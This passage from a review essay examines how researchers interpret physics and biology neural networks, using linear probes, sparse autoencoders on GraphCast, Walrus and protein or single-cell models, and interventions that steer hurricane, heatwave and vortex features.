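The same calculation works for other quantities a physicist might probe for:

| Target of the probe | $R^2$, r from 1 to 1.2 | $R^2$, r from 1 to 10 |
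|---|---|---|
| Distance, $r$ | 0.995 | 0.47 |
| Potential energy, proportional to $1/r$ | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| Force, proportional to $1/r^2$ | 1 | 1 |

All three candidate quantities would pass the probe on the narrow range. Force fits best on the wide range, but even a perfect score doesn't show that the network represents force, because other quantities, such as the brightness of a lamp, also fall as $1/r^2$. With the masses fixed, the neuron is a rescaled distance, and whether it acts as a force depends on what the later layers do with it.

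Patel and Wetzel describe the general situation. If $g(x)$ is the concept, a neuron may hold

$$f(x) = \phi(g(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is any smooth function that can be undone. They treat all such $f$ as one equivalence class, because they carry the same information. (Comparing gradients instead of values removes the unknown $\phi$, which is the basis of their own method.) A linear $\phi$ does no harm. A probe that can find kelvins can find degrees Celsius, and Beylich and colleagues could undo a linear change of representation between the layers of weather models with their translators. The trouble comes from a curved $\phi$, and it grows with the range of the data. Air temperature in kelvin varies by less than a factor of two, so most curves through it are fairly straight. Water vapour varies by a factor of thousands.

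A flexible probe would recover $r$ almost perfectly on both ranges, but it might compute things the network doesn't. A large gap between flexible and linear probes can mean that information is entangled across several activations, as in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, but here the gap is about 0.5 on the wide range with only one neuron. The two kinds of probe can also give opposite results about whether a change in training helped. In one simulated environment in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an additional training target made position harder to read with a linear probe but easier with a nonlinear one.

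Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, bend the target instead of the activations. Their Taylor probe looks for any combination

$$a_1 I + a_2 I^2 + \dots + a_n I^n$$

of powers of the quantity $I$ that a weighted sum of activations can match. For the $1/r^2$ neuron on the wide range, allowing a square would raise the score from 0.47 to 0.77, and a cube would raise it to 0.91. They tried the probe on small transformers, the network design behind language models, that had to work out the slope $w$ in $y = wx$ from examples. Some networks stored $w$, some stored its square, and some stored neither. When the researchers intervened to set $w$ to 0.5 in the networks with a square, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5. That makes sense, because squaring loses the sign.

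Gambhir and colleagues suggest using information-theoretic measures to relate hidden variables to physical quantities. One such measure, mutual information, stays the same under any invertible $\phi$, so distance gets the maximum score on both ranges. But potential energy and force get the same score, so mutual information cannot distinguish between equivalent forms.

How often real networks store quantities in a curved form has to be measured, and some of the evidence is reassuring. In *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026), linear probes on an atmospheric network recovered five variables with an $R^2$ of 0.67 to 0.85, and a nonlinear probe raised this by at most 0.02. However, this is an easy case because the network was trained on those variables.

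The planetary-orbit network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) is a harder case. It predicts positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, but when Liu and colleagues probed its first layer for the planet's coordinates, they got an $R^2$ of only 0.86. They argue that a network that encodes coordinates this poorly can't work out distances, let alone forces. They concede that the network could encode the coordinates nonlinearly, but reply that other training settings produce a good linear encoding. That shows a linear encoding is possible, but it doesn't rule out a nonlinear one in the original network.

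### Quantities that come as a package

Liu and colleagues also trained their own transformers on simulated orbits, varying how many past positions the network could use. They probed for the gravitational force, which Newton would have used to find the next position, and for the dimensions of the ellipse, which Kepler would have used. With two past positions, the probes' $R^2$ was about 0.999 for force and 0.9 for the ellipse; with 100, it was about 0.9 and 0.998. They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

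The difference goes in the direction one would expect. But a researcher who had only the second network, and probed it only for force, would have got 0.9 and might well have announced that it had learned gravity. Both networks score high on both targets because orbital mechanics links them. In the units of these simulations, an ellipse's half-length $a$ follows from the planet's distance and speed,

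$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{r} - v^2,$$

so a network that keeps track of position and speed has the ingredients for the ellipse whether it uses one or not. Force is hard to avoid too. For small time steps $\Delta t$, the force per unit mass is close to

$$\frac{\vec r_{n+1} - 2\vec r_n + \vec r_{n-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

a weighted sum of two inputs and the output. Some of the score for force probably comes free with accurate prediction.

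Kantamneni and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a mass on a spring and went further in resolving it. They considered three textbook methods for predicting the motion, each of which requires a different small matrix. Probes found all three matrices, with top scores of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84, but all three depend on the same two numbers, the spring's frequency and the time step. The researchers then generated artificial activations from the third matrix alone and probed them for the other two. The scores were close to those from the real activations, so the other two matrices could easily be by-products.

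Interventions separated the candidates better. When the researchers replaced the real activations with ones rebuilt from a single matrix, the third candidate, the matrix exponential, worked about ten times better than the next best. When they added friction to the spring, the probe scores fell to 0.51, 0.25 and 0.54, and the evidence for any one method became weak.

There is also a candidate that was not among the three. The position of a frictionless spring obeys

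$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega_0 \Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1},$$

which needs no velocity at all, and its cosine is an entry of the winning matrix. A network using this shortcut could look a lot like one using the matrix exponential.

Many of a model's features can correlate with the same physical quantity. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) found that about 10% of the features they extracted from a fluid model correlated with one measure of swirling more strongly than expected by chance.

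Physics has a remedy, because a simulation can vary quantities independently. Linguists can't do the same with English, since they can't separate plural nouns from everything that normally accompanies them. In the $1/r^2$ example, if one mass $m$ varies between 1 and 10 regardless of distance, the force is proportional to $m/r^2$. On the narrow range, the neuron that stores $1/r^2$ keeps its score of 0.995 for distance, but its score for force drops from 1 to 0.05. For a neuron that stores the force, the scores would be the other way round.

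The remedy has limits. No choice of masses or intervention can separate $r$ from $1/r^2$, because changing one changes the other. In the simulated gas from the previous section, internal energy density is always 1.5 times the pressure, so the question of which one the network "really" represents has no answer. Other quantities can be separated, but only with unrealistic inputs. For example, large-scale winds nearly balance the pressure gradient. A researcher can feed a weather model a map in which they don't, but the training data contained nothing like it, so the model may process it differently.

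### How high a score counts as "present"

An $R^2$ can take any value up to 1, and researchers have very different standards for a good score. Liu and colleagues call 0.9 relatively poor. Kantamneni and colleagues describe quantities with scores from 0.66 upwards as well encoded, and *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* describes variables with scores from 0.67 upwards as surviving "in a readable, physically organized form". Each description may be fair in its own setting, but a reader who saw only the descriptions would rank the results in the wrong order.

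A probe's error on a physical quantity can be stated in that quantity's units, whereas a probe for sarcasm has no comparable unit of error. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity, the probe's typical error is $\sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}$. For the $1/r^2$ neuron, that is 0.004 on the narrow range and 1.9 on the wide one, and an engineer can say whether an error of 1.9 matters. Even a probe with a high $R^2$ can have a large error. If the energies in a set of molecules have a standard deviation of 100 kcal/mol, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.99 is typically wrong by 10 kcal/mol, ten times what chemists usually tolerate.

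The lack of a natural threshold is a weak objection, and physicists are in a better position than most to deal with it. But units can't determine how precisely the network needs to represent the quantity.

### What counts as a thing in a fluid

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) looked for interpretable features in GraphCast, but first had to ask what a feature of the atmosphere is. They point out that concepts in language are described in language. For dynamical systems, researchers have proposed defining features by what the flow carries along together, what compresses the information in it, or what helps to predict it. MacMillan and Ouellette doubt that one general definition will do.

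For tropical cyclones, the researchers used yes-or-no maps that volunteers had drawn for an existing dataset. These maps are a starting point, but the researchers worry that a feature that seems to track hurricanes might just respond wherever vorticity, the local spin of the air, exceeds some threshold. Real hurricanes have high vorticity, so agreement with the maps can't rule this out.

Forecasters name an Atlantic storm once its sustained winds reach 39 miles per hour, but this threshold is a convention, and there is no reason to expect a network's behaviour to change at that speed. Vague concepts are common outside physics too. For example, annotators disagree about which comments are toxic. Probes for vague concepts can still be useful, but patterns in language are easier to identify because millions of fluent speakers can look at twenty examples and say what they have in common. Very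 few people could do that with twenty patterns in the wind field at 300 hectopascals.

The disagreement also concerns structures, such as eddies, more than quantities. Meteorologists may dispute where an eddy ends, but not what pressure is.

### Proteins, where curators have already named the parts

Proteins are a useful intermediate case. They are physical objects, and much of what matters about them is continuous geometry, but biologists have spent decades naming their parts. The database Swiss-Prot, for example, marks which positions in a protein belong to features such as binding sites. Protein language models are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones.

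Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the small protein model ESM-2-8M. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared these features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts and counted a match when the F1 score, which combines how often a feature is right with how much of the concept it finds, was above 0.5. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts. In the best layer for individual neurons, 46 neurons matched, covering 15 concepts. A network with shuffled parameters had no matches.

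Even with good labels, the scoring took some judgement. One feature responded to just two positions in a family of enzymes. Its responses always fell within the labelled region, but that region is hundreds of amino acids long, so they covered only 1.1% of the labelled positions. Simon and Zou counted a region as found if the feature responded anywhere in it, which raised the figure to 100%. This rule is reasonable, and some of their matches depend on it.

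Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than a fifth of the features, but more of the concepts can be matched in larger networks. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) matched 233 of 476 concepts in a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, compared with 72 to 95 in the version with 8 million. This suggests that more capable networks don't necessarily represent proteins in less familiar terms.

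The unlabelled features are harder to judge. *RumiFold* (2026) could label 21.3% of the features for the newer protein model ESM-C. It describes this as a lower bound, because it counts a missing database entry as a "no" even if nobody has studied that part of the protein. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of a similar dictionary. That 100% figure carries little information, because a procedure that describes every feature can't show which ones have no good description.

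Unnamed features can also be described with measurements. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, replaced names with 44 numbers describing the protein around each position, mainly how its backbone curves, twists and touches itself. In the three layers they report, 84 to 94% of features were related to this geometry beyond chance, but mostly weakly. On new proteins, only 5 to 18% of those that were related scored above 0.3 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.01 and a perfect score is 1.

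Geometry was most useful for telling apart features that share a name. Four features had the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each responded to a different part of that domain. The shapes mostly came from AlphaFold, another neural network, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the test partly circular.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a network that predicts the melting temperature of small antibody fragments. Some features associated with high melting temperatures corresponded to disulfide bonds, a well-known stabiliser, while others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had yet identified as stabilising. An expert had to interpret each feature by hand.

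### Single-cell models, where the names fit but the biology doesn't

Geneformer and scGPT were each trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in five biological databases. These rates look better than the protein results, but the test was easier, because a feature passed if its top 20 genes overlapped with any listed gene group more than chance would predict.

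The important test concerned transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. In 92 of 100 cases, at least one feature of Geneformer changed. But the change matched the genes that a transcription factor is known to control for only 3 of 48 factors. Training the autoencoder on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5, though three factors lost their match.

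The likely reason is that genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so a network can learn which genes go together without learning which controls which. A separate study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), found that simple baselines using one gene at a time predicted the effects of such experiments better than the networks' attention weights did. The baselines scored 0.81 to 0.88 and the attention weights scored 0.70, where guessing gets 0.5. Part of the failure with transcription factors may come from checking the results against a database of known targets that is far from complete.

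About half of Geneformer's features matched no database entry. Nearly all of these (95 to 98.5%) were active alongside features that did match one. This is weak evidence that they represent unnamed biology, because the groups used in the test included 96 to 99.5% of all features, so almost any feature would have passed. Kendiukhov concludes only that most of the unmatched features are probably not random noise.

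### How much of the argument survives

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, contrast the successes on protein models with the failures on single cells and orbits. They conclude that the main obstacle is that networks often predict well without learning the mechanism. That may be right, and it counts against blaming the failures on a lack of names for the quantities. Gravitational force and the targets of transcription factors are among the best-defined concepts in their fields, so researchers knew exactly what to look for, but they still got weak or ambiguous results.

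Probing often works for known physical quantities, so the claim that it fails for physical quantities in general is much too broad. An exact definition, a unit and a simulation also make the result easier to check than most results about language. A linear probe can miss a known quantity that is encoded along a curve, but a better probe or a different range of data will usually reveal it. Correlated targets are a more serious problem, and separating them requires interventions or data that break the correlation. If a physical law makes two quantities interchangeable, there is no fact about which one the network represents.

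The argument holds fully only for quantities nobody has defined, such as whatever the 0.37 at the grid point near Lisbon stands for.

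## Finding features without labels and testing them by changing them

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on a hidden layer without a list of quantities to look for. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the layer's activations as closely as it can, using only a few features at a time. Researchers name the features after training, so they can find a quantity that nobody has defined and map where and when it is active. They usually rank the autoencoder's thousands of features by some measure, name the top ones, and then intervene on those to see whether the network's output changes, though several studies omit the interventions.

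### Three features in two activations

A single activation is hard to read partly because a network may store more features than it has activations, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as only a few features are present at once. Suppose a layer with two activations stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

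At some moment the activations are (−1, 1.73). The first number alone doesn't determine which feature is present, because $2d_2$ and $2d_3$ both give −1. The two numbers together equal $2d_2$, but they also equal $d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3$ and infinitely many other sums. Only $2d_2$ uses a single feature, so preferring sums with few features makes the problem solvable.

In a real network nobody knows the directions, so the autoencoder has to learn them. MacMillan and Ouellette trained one on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network. They ran GraphCast for one six-hour step from every six-hourly map in about 40 years of ERA5 and saved the activations after the eighth of its 16 layers. GraphCast has 512 activations at each of 40,962 points on the globe, so this gave them 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers. For each list $h$, the autoencoder computes

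$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b$ and multiplies the result by a matrix with 4,096 rows, which gives one score per feature. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results to get the copy $\hat{h}$. Every direction has length 1, so the scores in $z$ measure how strongly each feature is present.

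Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert + \beta\,\lVert (h - \hat{h}) - \hat{e} \rVert.$$

The first term is the error of the copy. The second term trains features that never make it into the top 32 and would otherwise get no training. It makes the autoencoder predict its own error from these dead features alone, and $\hat{e}$ is that prediction. The weight $\beta$ is 1/32. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the scores.

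A dictionary of this kind represents some physical quantities awkwardly. In most versions the scores can't be negative, so a quantity that swings above and below its average needs two features. GraphCast's dictionary has such a pair, with one feature active where rainfall is unusually high and another where it is unusually low. A travelling wave needs more than two features. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) stresses that features of a flow simulator have to capture continuous motion rather than discrete concepts.

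An autoencoder can also copy activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the TopK type recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were common ones. This is a concern for scientists looking for something new, which may well be rare.

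### Naming the features of GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette chose which of the 4,096 features to look at by measuring how each one's global average varies over time. Across all the features, this variation had clear peaks at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half-day peak probably comes from features that respond to daytime conditions on one side of the planet and again, twelve hours later, on the other. One feature was active over rainforests in daylight, most strongly over the Amazon. Another followed the seasonal heating of deserts.

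Two features with a yearly cycle tracked the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives sea ice as an input nor predicts it, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from the state of the air, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks every year and GraphCast receives the time of year, so a feature for "late winter near the pole" would match quite well without any information about ice. Years with unusually little ice would be a better test, because the time of year doesn't predict them.

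As a control, they trained a second autoencoder on a GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and yearly peaks, because the weather follows those cycles, so the peaks are not evidence that GraphCast learned anything. Judged by eye, many of the 20 most active features in the trained network resembled weather patterns, while those in the random one mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. Standard scores might not have separated the two networks any better. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common measures don't always distinguish features of a trained language model from those of a random one. Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead, freezing part of it at random values. In tests on language models, its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully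 trained autoencoder.

For tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette could use yes-or-no maps drawn by volunteers as labels. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each feature to predict, from the feature's score at a point, whether that point lies in a cyclone. They rated the classifiers by the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of flagged points that lie in a cyclone and $R$ is the share of cyclone points that were flagged. The best feature, number 3243, had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Feature 3243 was active in all the major cyclone regions and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida.

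The neuron's score is better than chance, although MacMillan and Ouellette call it essentially random. About 10,000 points lie outside a cyclone for every one inside, so random guessing can't score above 0.0002. The neuron carries some information but is useless as a detector. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary linear probe on all 512 activations, which might detect cyclones as well as the feature does. The autoencoder's advantage is that it found the direction before anyone supplied a label.

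The advantage over neurons was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to places like California. A single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, and all but one of the autoencoders scored higher, but not by much. For blocking, where a stationary high-pressure area holds up the normal movement of weather, no feature in any of the dictionaries scored above 0.1. The scores don't show whether GraphCast lacks a separate feature for blocking or the autoencoders missed it.

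### Five dictionaries for one layer

Feature 3243 comes from one training run of one autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on a language model, changing only the random starting values. In one case, two autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, which best recovered known directions in Korznikov and colleagues' test, were more sensitive to the starting values than an older type.

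Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, repeated the exercise on GraphCast's eighth layer with five autoencoders and 205 cyclones. They scored each feature by the overlap between the points where it is active and the area of strong wind around each storm, so their F1 isn't quite comparable with the earlier one. Every autoencoder had a cyclone feature, but the best F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. The autoencoders also differed in whether one feature stood out as the cyclone feature. In one, the best feature scored 0.512 and the next 0.203, while in another the top two were only 0.027 apart.

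Even the strongest feature doesn't track a storm through its whole life. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.846 at the peak, and faded before the storm did. Liu and colleagues also checked how well each feature's activity matched the pattern of low pressure around the storm. Some features that matched the storm's position well also matched the pressure pattern, while others had the opposite pattern. Information about a cyclone seems to be spread over several features, in a way that changes from one dictionary to the next.

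Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial explanation from language models. The features that reappear in every run carry most of the information that matters for the output. The unstable features differ from run to run but lie in the same low-dimensional regions of the activation space, much as two people can draw axes at different angles on the same sheet of paper. A name given to one unstable feature would then describe the choice of axes as much as the network.

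Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared the best cyclone feature with the storm's current position and its position six hours later. Regardless of which dictionary one picks, the features up to layer 7 matched the current position at least as well as the later one, while those from layer 8 onwards matched the later position better. This agrees with the maps that Beylich and colleagues decoded from intermediate layers, where the forecast improved gradually. Liu and colleagues' result shows the change for the position of a single storm.

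### Enstrophy and the features of Walrus

Most of what happens in a fluid isn't catalogued the way cyclones are, so Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked features by a physical measurement instead. They studied Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters that the research group Polymathic AI trained on simulations of 19 physical systems, including plasmas and sound waves. Their autoencoder turned the 2,816 activations of a middle layer into 22,528 features. Their test case was shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and the boundaries roll up into vortices.

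The measurement was enstrophy, the total amount of squared spin in the flow:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int \omega^2\,dA, \qquad \omega = \frac{\partial u_y}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial u_x}{\partial y},$$

where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the two components of the velocity and $\omega$ is the vorticity. For every time step of a reference simulation, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up each feature's activity over the whole flow, and then calculated the rank correlation of this total with enstrophy. The best feature reached 0.85. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values among the time steps 100 times, and 99% of the shuffled correlations were below 0.30. That is the threshold that about 10% of the features exceeded (a figure caption in the paper gives 6%), when chance alone would put 1% there. They conclude that enstrophy doesn't single out the features that matter.

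There may be a simple reason for this. In a two-dimensional flow that nothing stirs, viscosity $\nu$ can only reduce enstrophy:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt} = -2\nu \int |\nabla \omega|^2\,dA \le 0.$$

A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, and if enstrophy falls at every step, that order is the reverse of the time order. Any feature that fades steadily during the simulation will therefore score near 1, whatever it responds to. Shuffling destroys the trend, so the threshold set by shuffling is too low. In a second ranking, apparently by the rate at which enstrophy changes, the best correlation was only 0.50 against a threshold of 0.48, which fits this explanation. Comparing features with enstrophy across locations at a single time would avoid the problem.

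The maps of the top features were also hard to interpret. In two simulations with different viscosities, the same features were active in similar places early on. Feature 7090 marked one set of fluid layers and feature 8245 marked the layers in between. Later the resemblance disappeared, and in a third simulation even the top features had no clear pattern. Perhaps a feature that follows one side of a straight boundary has no obvious counterpart once the boundary has rolled up into a spiral. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald don't rule out their autoencoder or their choice of layer as the cause, and they advise caution about claims that such networks have learned physics.

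*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a cleaner result from networks that each solve one known equation. It applied sparse autoencoders to networks for 12 equations, with null networks as a control and a preregistered test, much as Gambhir and colleagues recommend. Some features tracked shocks and fronts, and removing them changed the solution at those locations. Networks that had failed to solve their equation lacked these features and mostly had features that tracked position. However, the researchers already knew each equation, so they knew which terms to look for.

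### Making a hurricane stronger

A feature with a good label may still have no effect on the forecast. To find out, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the score of feature 3243 while GraphCast was running. They multiplied it by $1 + \gamma$ and left everything else alone, including the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to copy. The change works out as

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \gamma\, z_f\, d_f,$$

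where $z_f$ is the feature's score at a point and $d_f$ its direction. Wherever the feature is inactive, $z_f$ is zero and nothing changes, so the intervention is mostly confined to the storm.

They started a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida from 28 August 2021, just before the storm intensified rapidly, and applied the change at each of the 40 steps. As $\gamma$ increased from −0.5 to 0.5, the winds grew steadily stronger and the central pressure fell. The track stayed roughly the same, and the storm still died out over land. Only the largest increase produced a runaway storm that no longer looked physical. Other cyclones responded similarly.

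MacMillan and Ouellette then checked whether the altered storms still obeyed some basic balances of the atmosphere. Air has to flow in wherever it flows out, and the pressure at each height has to support the weight of the air above. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pull of the low pressure also has to match the wind:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f_C\,v.$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the wind around it, $g$ gravity, and $f_C$ a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude, if a wind of 40 metres per second 100 kilometres from the eye becomes 20% faster, the pressure surface has to be about 40% steeper to balance it. For moderate values of $\gamma$, the wind and slope still matched well after the intervention, which they would not have done if it had only strengthened the winds.

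This is good evidence that the feature affects the predicted strength of the storm, but weaker evidence that it represents a physically complete hurricane. The eight layers after the intervention were all trained on balanced weather, and they might restore the balance after almost any moderate disturbance. MacMillan and Ouellette mention this possibility and leave it to future research. Pushing the activations equally hard in an unrelated direction and checking the balances again would largely settle the question.

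Cheon (2026) did a similar experiment for heatwaves in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, using a smaller weather network, SONNY. His autoencoder learns a separate response curve for each feature, so a feature can stay near zero until conditions cross a threshold. Without using labels, he ranked the features by how concentrated they were on the map and found one over western Europe that peaked on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. Adding its direction to the activations on the days of the heatwave warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 degrees on average, and by more than 3 degrees in parts of France and Spain, but hardly changed the rest of the map.

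The feature's map closely overlapped the blocking high behind the heatwave, so Cheon may have found in SONNY what MacMillan and Ouellette couldn't find in GraphCast. He also argues that the response curves are essential, because the nearest feature in an ordinary autoencoder was 51 degrees away from the heatwave. His evidence for this comes largely from one type of event, and dictionaries differ so much between training runs that another ordinary autoencoder might have done better. His features are also not very sparse in time, as the typical one was active on 51 of 53 test days.

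### The feature tied to the mesh

GraphCast computes on a mesh built from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Its designers divided each triangle into four, six times over, but kept the long connections between the original corners. Some points therefore exchange information over much longer distances than their neighbours. MacMillan and Ouellette noticed features whose maps showed this mesh instead of weather, and called these features spurious and potentially undesirable.

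Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to find out whether GraphCast depends on such features. To identify them, they rotated all the input weather around the globe by five different angles. A feature that responds to weather should move with it, while a feature tied to the mesh should stay put. For each feature they calculated

$$s = \mathrm{corr}(\text{stays}) - \mathrm{corr}(\text{follows}),$$

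the correlation of the rotated run with the original map minus its correlation with a rotated copy of that map. Six features had an $s$ of at least 0.5 at all five angles.

They then set one feature at a time to zero throughout two-day forecasts from six starting dates in 2020. Removing one of the mesh features raised the global error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature that marks a fixed area of land of comparable size made almost no difference to this error. Removing a feature associated with vorticity also made almost no difference globally, but it mattered locally. The other mesh features had smaller effects, especially those that covered little of the globe.

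So a feature can matter a great deal to the forecast without representing anything in the atmosphere. The mesh feature's role in GraphCast is less clear. Gu and Last suggest that mesh features might help carry local information around the globe, but removing one of them hardly changed the effects of an intervention on a storm. The feature may also matter only because it is close to a constant. It is always active at the same points, and the later layers learned to work with it present, so setting it to zero would disrupt them even if it carried no information. The land feature is some evidence against this explanation, since it is fixed too. Replacing the mesh feature with its average value, instead of zero, would test the explanation more directly.

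Removal can help find unnamed quantities because it doesn't require knowing what a feature represents. One could remove each of the 4,096 features in turn, rank them by how much the forecast worsens, and study the top-ranked ones that match no known variable. With Gu and Last's six starting dates, this would take about 200,000 six-hour steps, a little over three times as many as MacMillan and Ouellette ran to train their autoencoder. The top-ranked features might turn out to be like the mesh feature rather than unnamed physical quantities.

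### Choosing the strength in hindsight

GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast hurricanes intensify, and Gu and Last also tried to correct this by changing the model internally. They labelled features by averaging the weather at the places and times where each one was active. They associated feature 2401 with convection because it was active where air was rising unusually fast, and feature 3316 with spin in the lower atmosphere. To estimate the false positive rate, they ran the procedure on data with no real matches, and it labelled 2.7% of the features. This makes the labels fairly trustworthy as correlations, and Gu and Last treat them only as correlations.

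They forecast seven rapidly intensifying storms and changed one feature at a time within 1,500 kilometres of the storm's starting position:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + (a - 1)\,\max(z - z_{\text{normal}},\ 0).$$

Here $z_{\text{normal}}$ is the feature's usual score for that place and season when there is no storm. Setting $a = 0$ removes the excess the storm causes, $a = 1$ changes nothing, and values above 1 amplify it.

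Removing the excess weakened the predicted storms by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the convection feature and 3.0 for the spin feature. Doing the same to comparison features that are active about as often around the globe changed the storms by less than 0.1 hectopascals. However, inside the storms these comparison features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so removing their activity was expected to have little effect. Random directions of equal size make a fairer comparison. Gu and Last tested these for the convection features but left them out of their plotted comparison.

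Amplifying the convection feature looked impressive at first. With the best value of $a$ for each storm, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51%. But a forecaster doesn't know the best value until the storm is over. Gu and Last therefore also chose $a$ for each storm from the other six. They added a standard statistical correction for comparison, which simply adds GraphCast's average miss on the other six storms to the forecast pressure. The errors below are in hectopascals, measured against ERA5:

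| Storm | Unmodified forecast | Convection, best $a$ in hindsight | Convection, $a$ from other storms | Spin, $a$ from other storms | Statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
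| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

Without hindsight, the median error with the convection feature was 7.43, worse than leaving the forecast alone. The intervention still helped in five of the seven storms, if only slightly in some, but it made Haishen and Haiyan far too deep. The spin feature did much better, improving the forecasts for all seven storms, always with the highest setting that Gu and Last tried. Its median error of 2.54 was close to the statistical correction's 2.28. The intervention has the advantage of changing the whole storm, including the winds, while the correction changes only one reported number.

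Neither method is ready for use, because all seven storms intensified rapidly. Amplifying the spin feature in every storm would presumably exaggerate the ordinary ones. ERA5, the target, is also too coarse to resolve the centre of a hurricane. Its lowest pressures for these storms are more than 40 hectopascals above the best measurements, so a forecast with an error of 2.5 relative to ERA5 is still far from the real storm's pressure.

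Amplifying the "convection" feature deepens storms, as one would expect if it represented convection, but so does amplifying the spin feature or the cyclone feature. Testing a label therefore requires a more specific prediction. If feature 2401 represents convection, amplifying it should speed up the rising air before it lowers the pressure, and amplifying the spin feature shouldn't produce these effects in that order.

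### Steering Walrus

Some interventions don't need an autoencoder. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, ran Walrus on shear flows with vortices and on smooth ones, averaged the activations in its last layer for each group, and took the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{vortices}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{smooth flow}).$$

This does require labels, because someone has to sort the simulations into the two groups. Subtracting $\Delta$ while Walrus was running made vortices disappear, and adding it to a smooth flow created them. Other pairs of groups gave directions that changed how much the fluid mixed and how fast the simulation ran.

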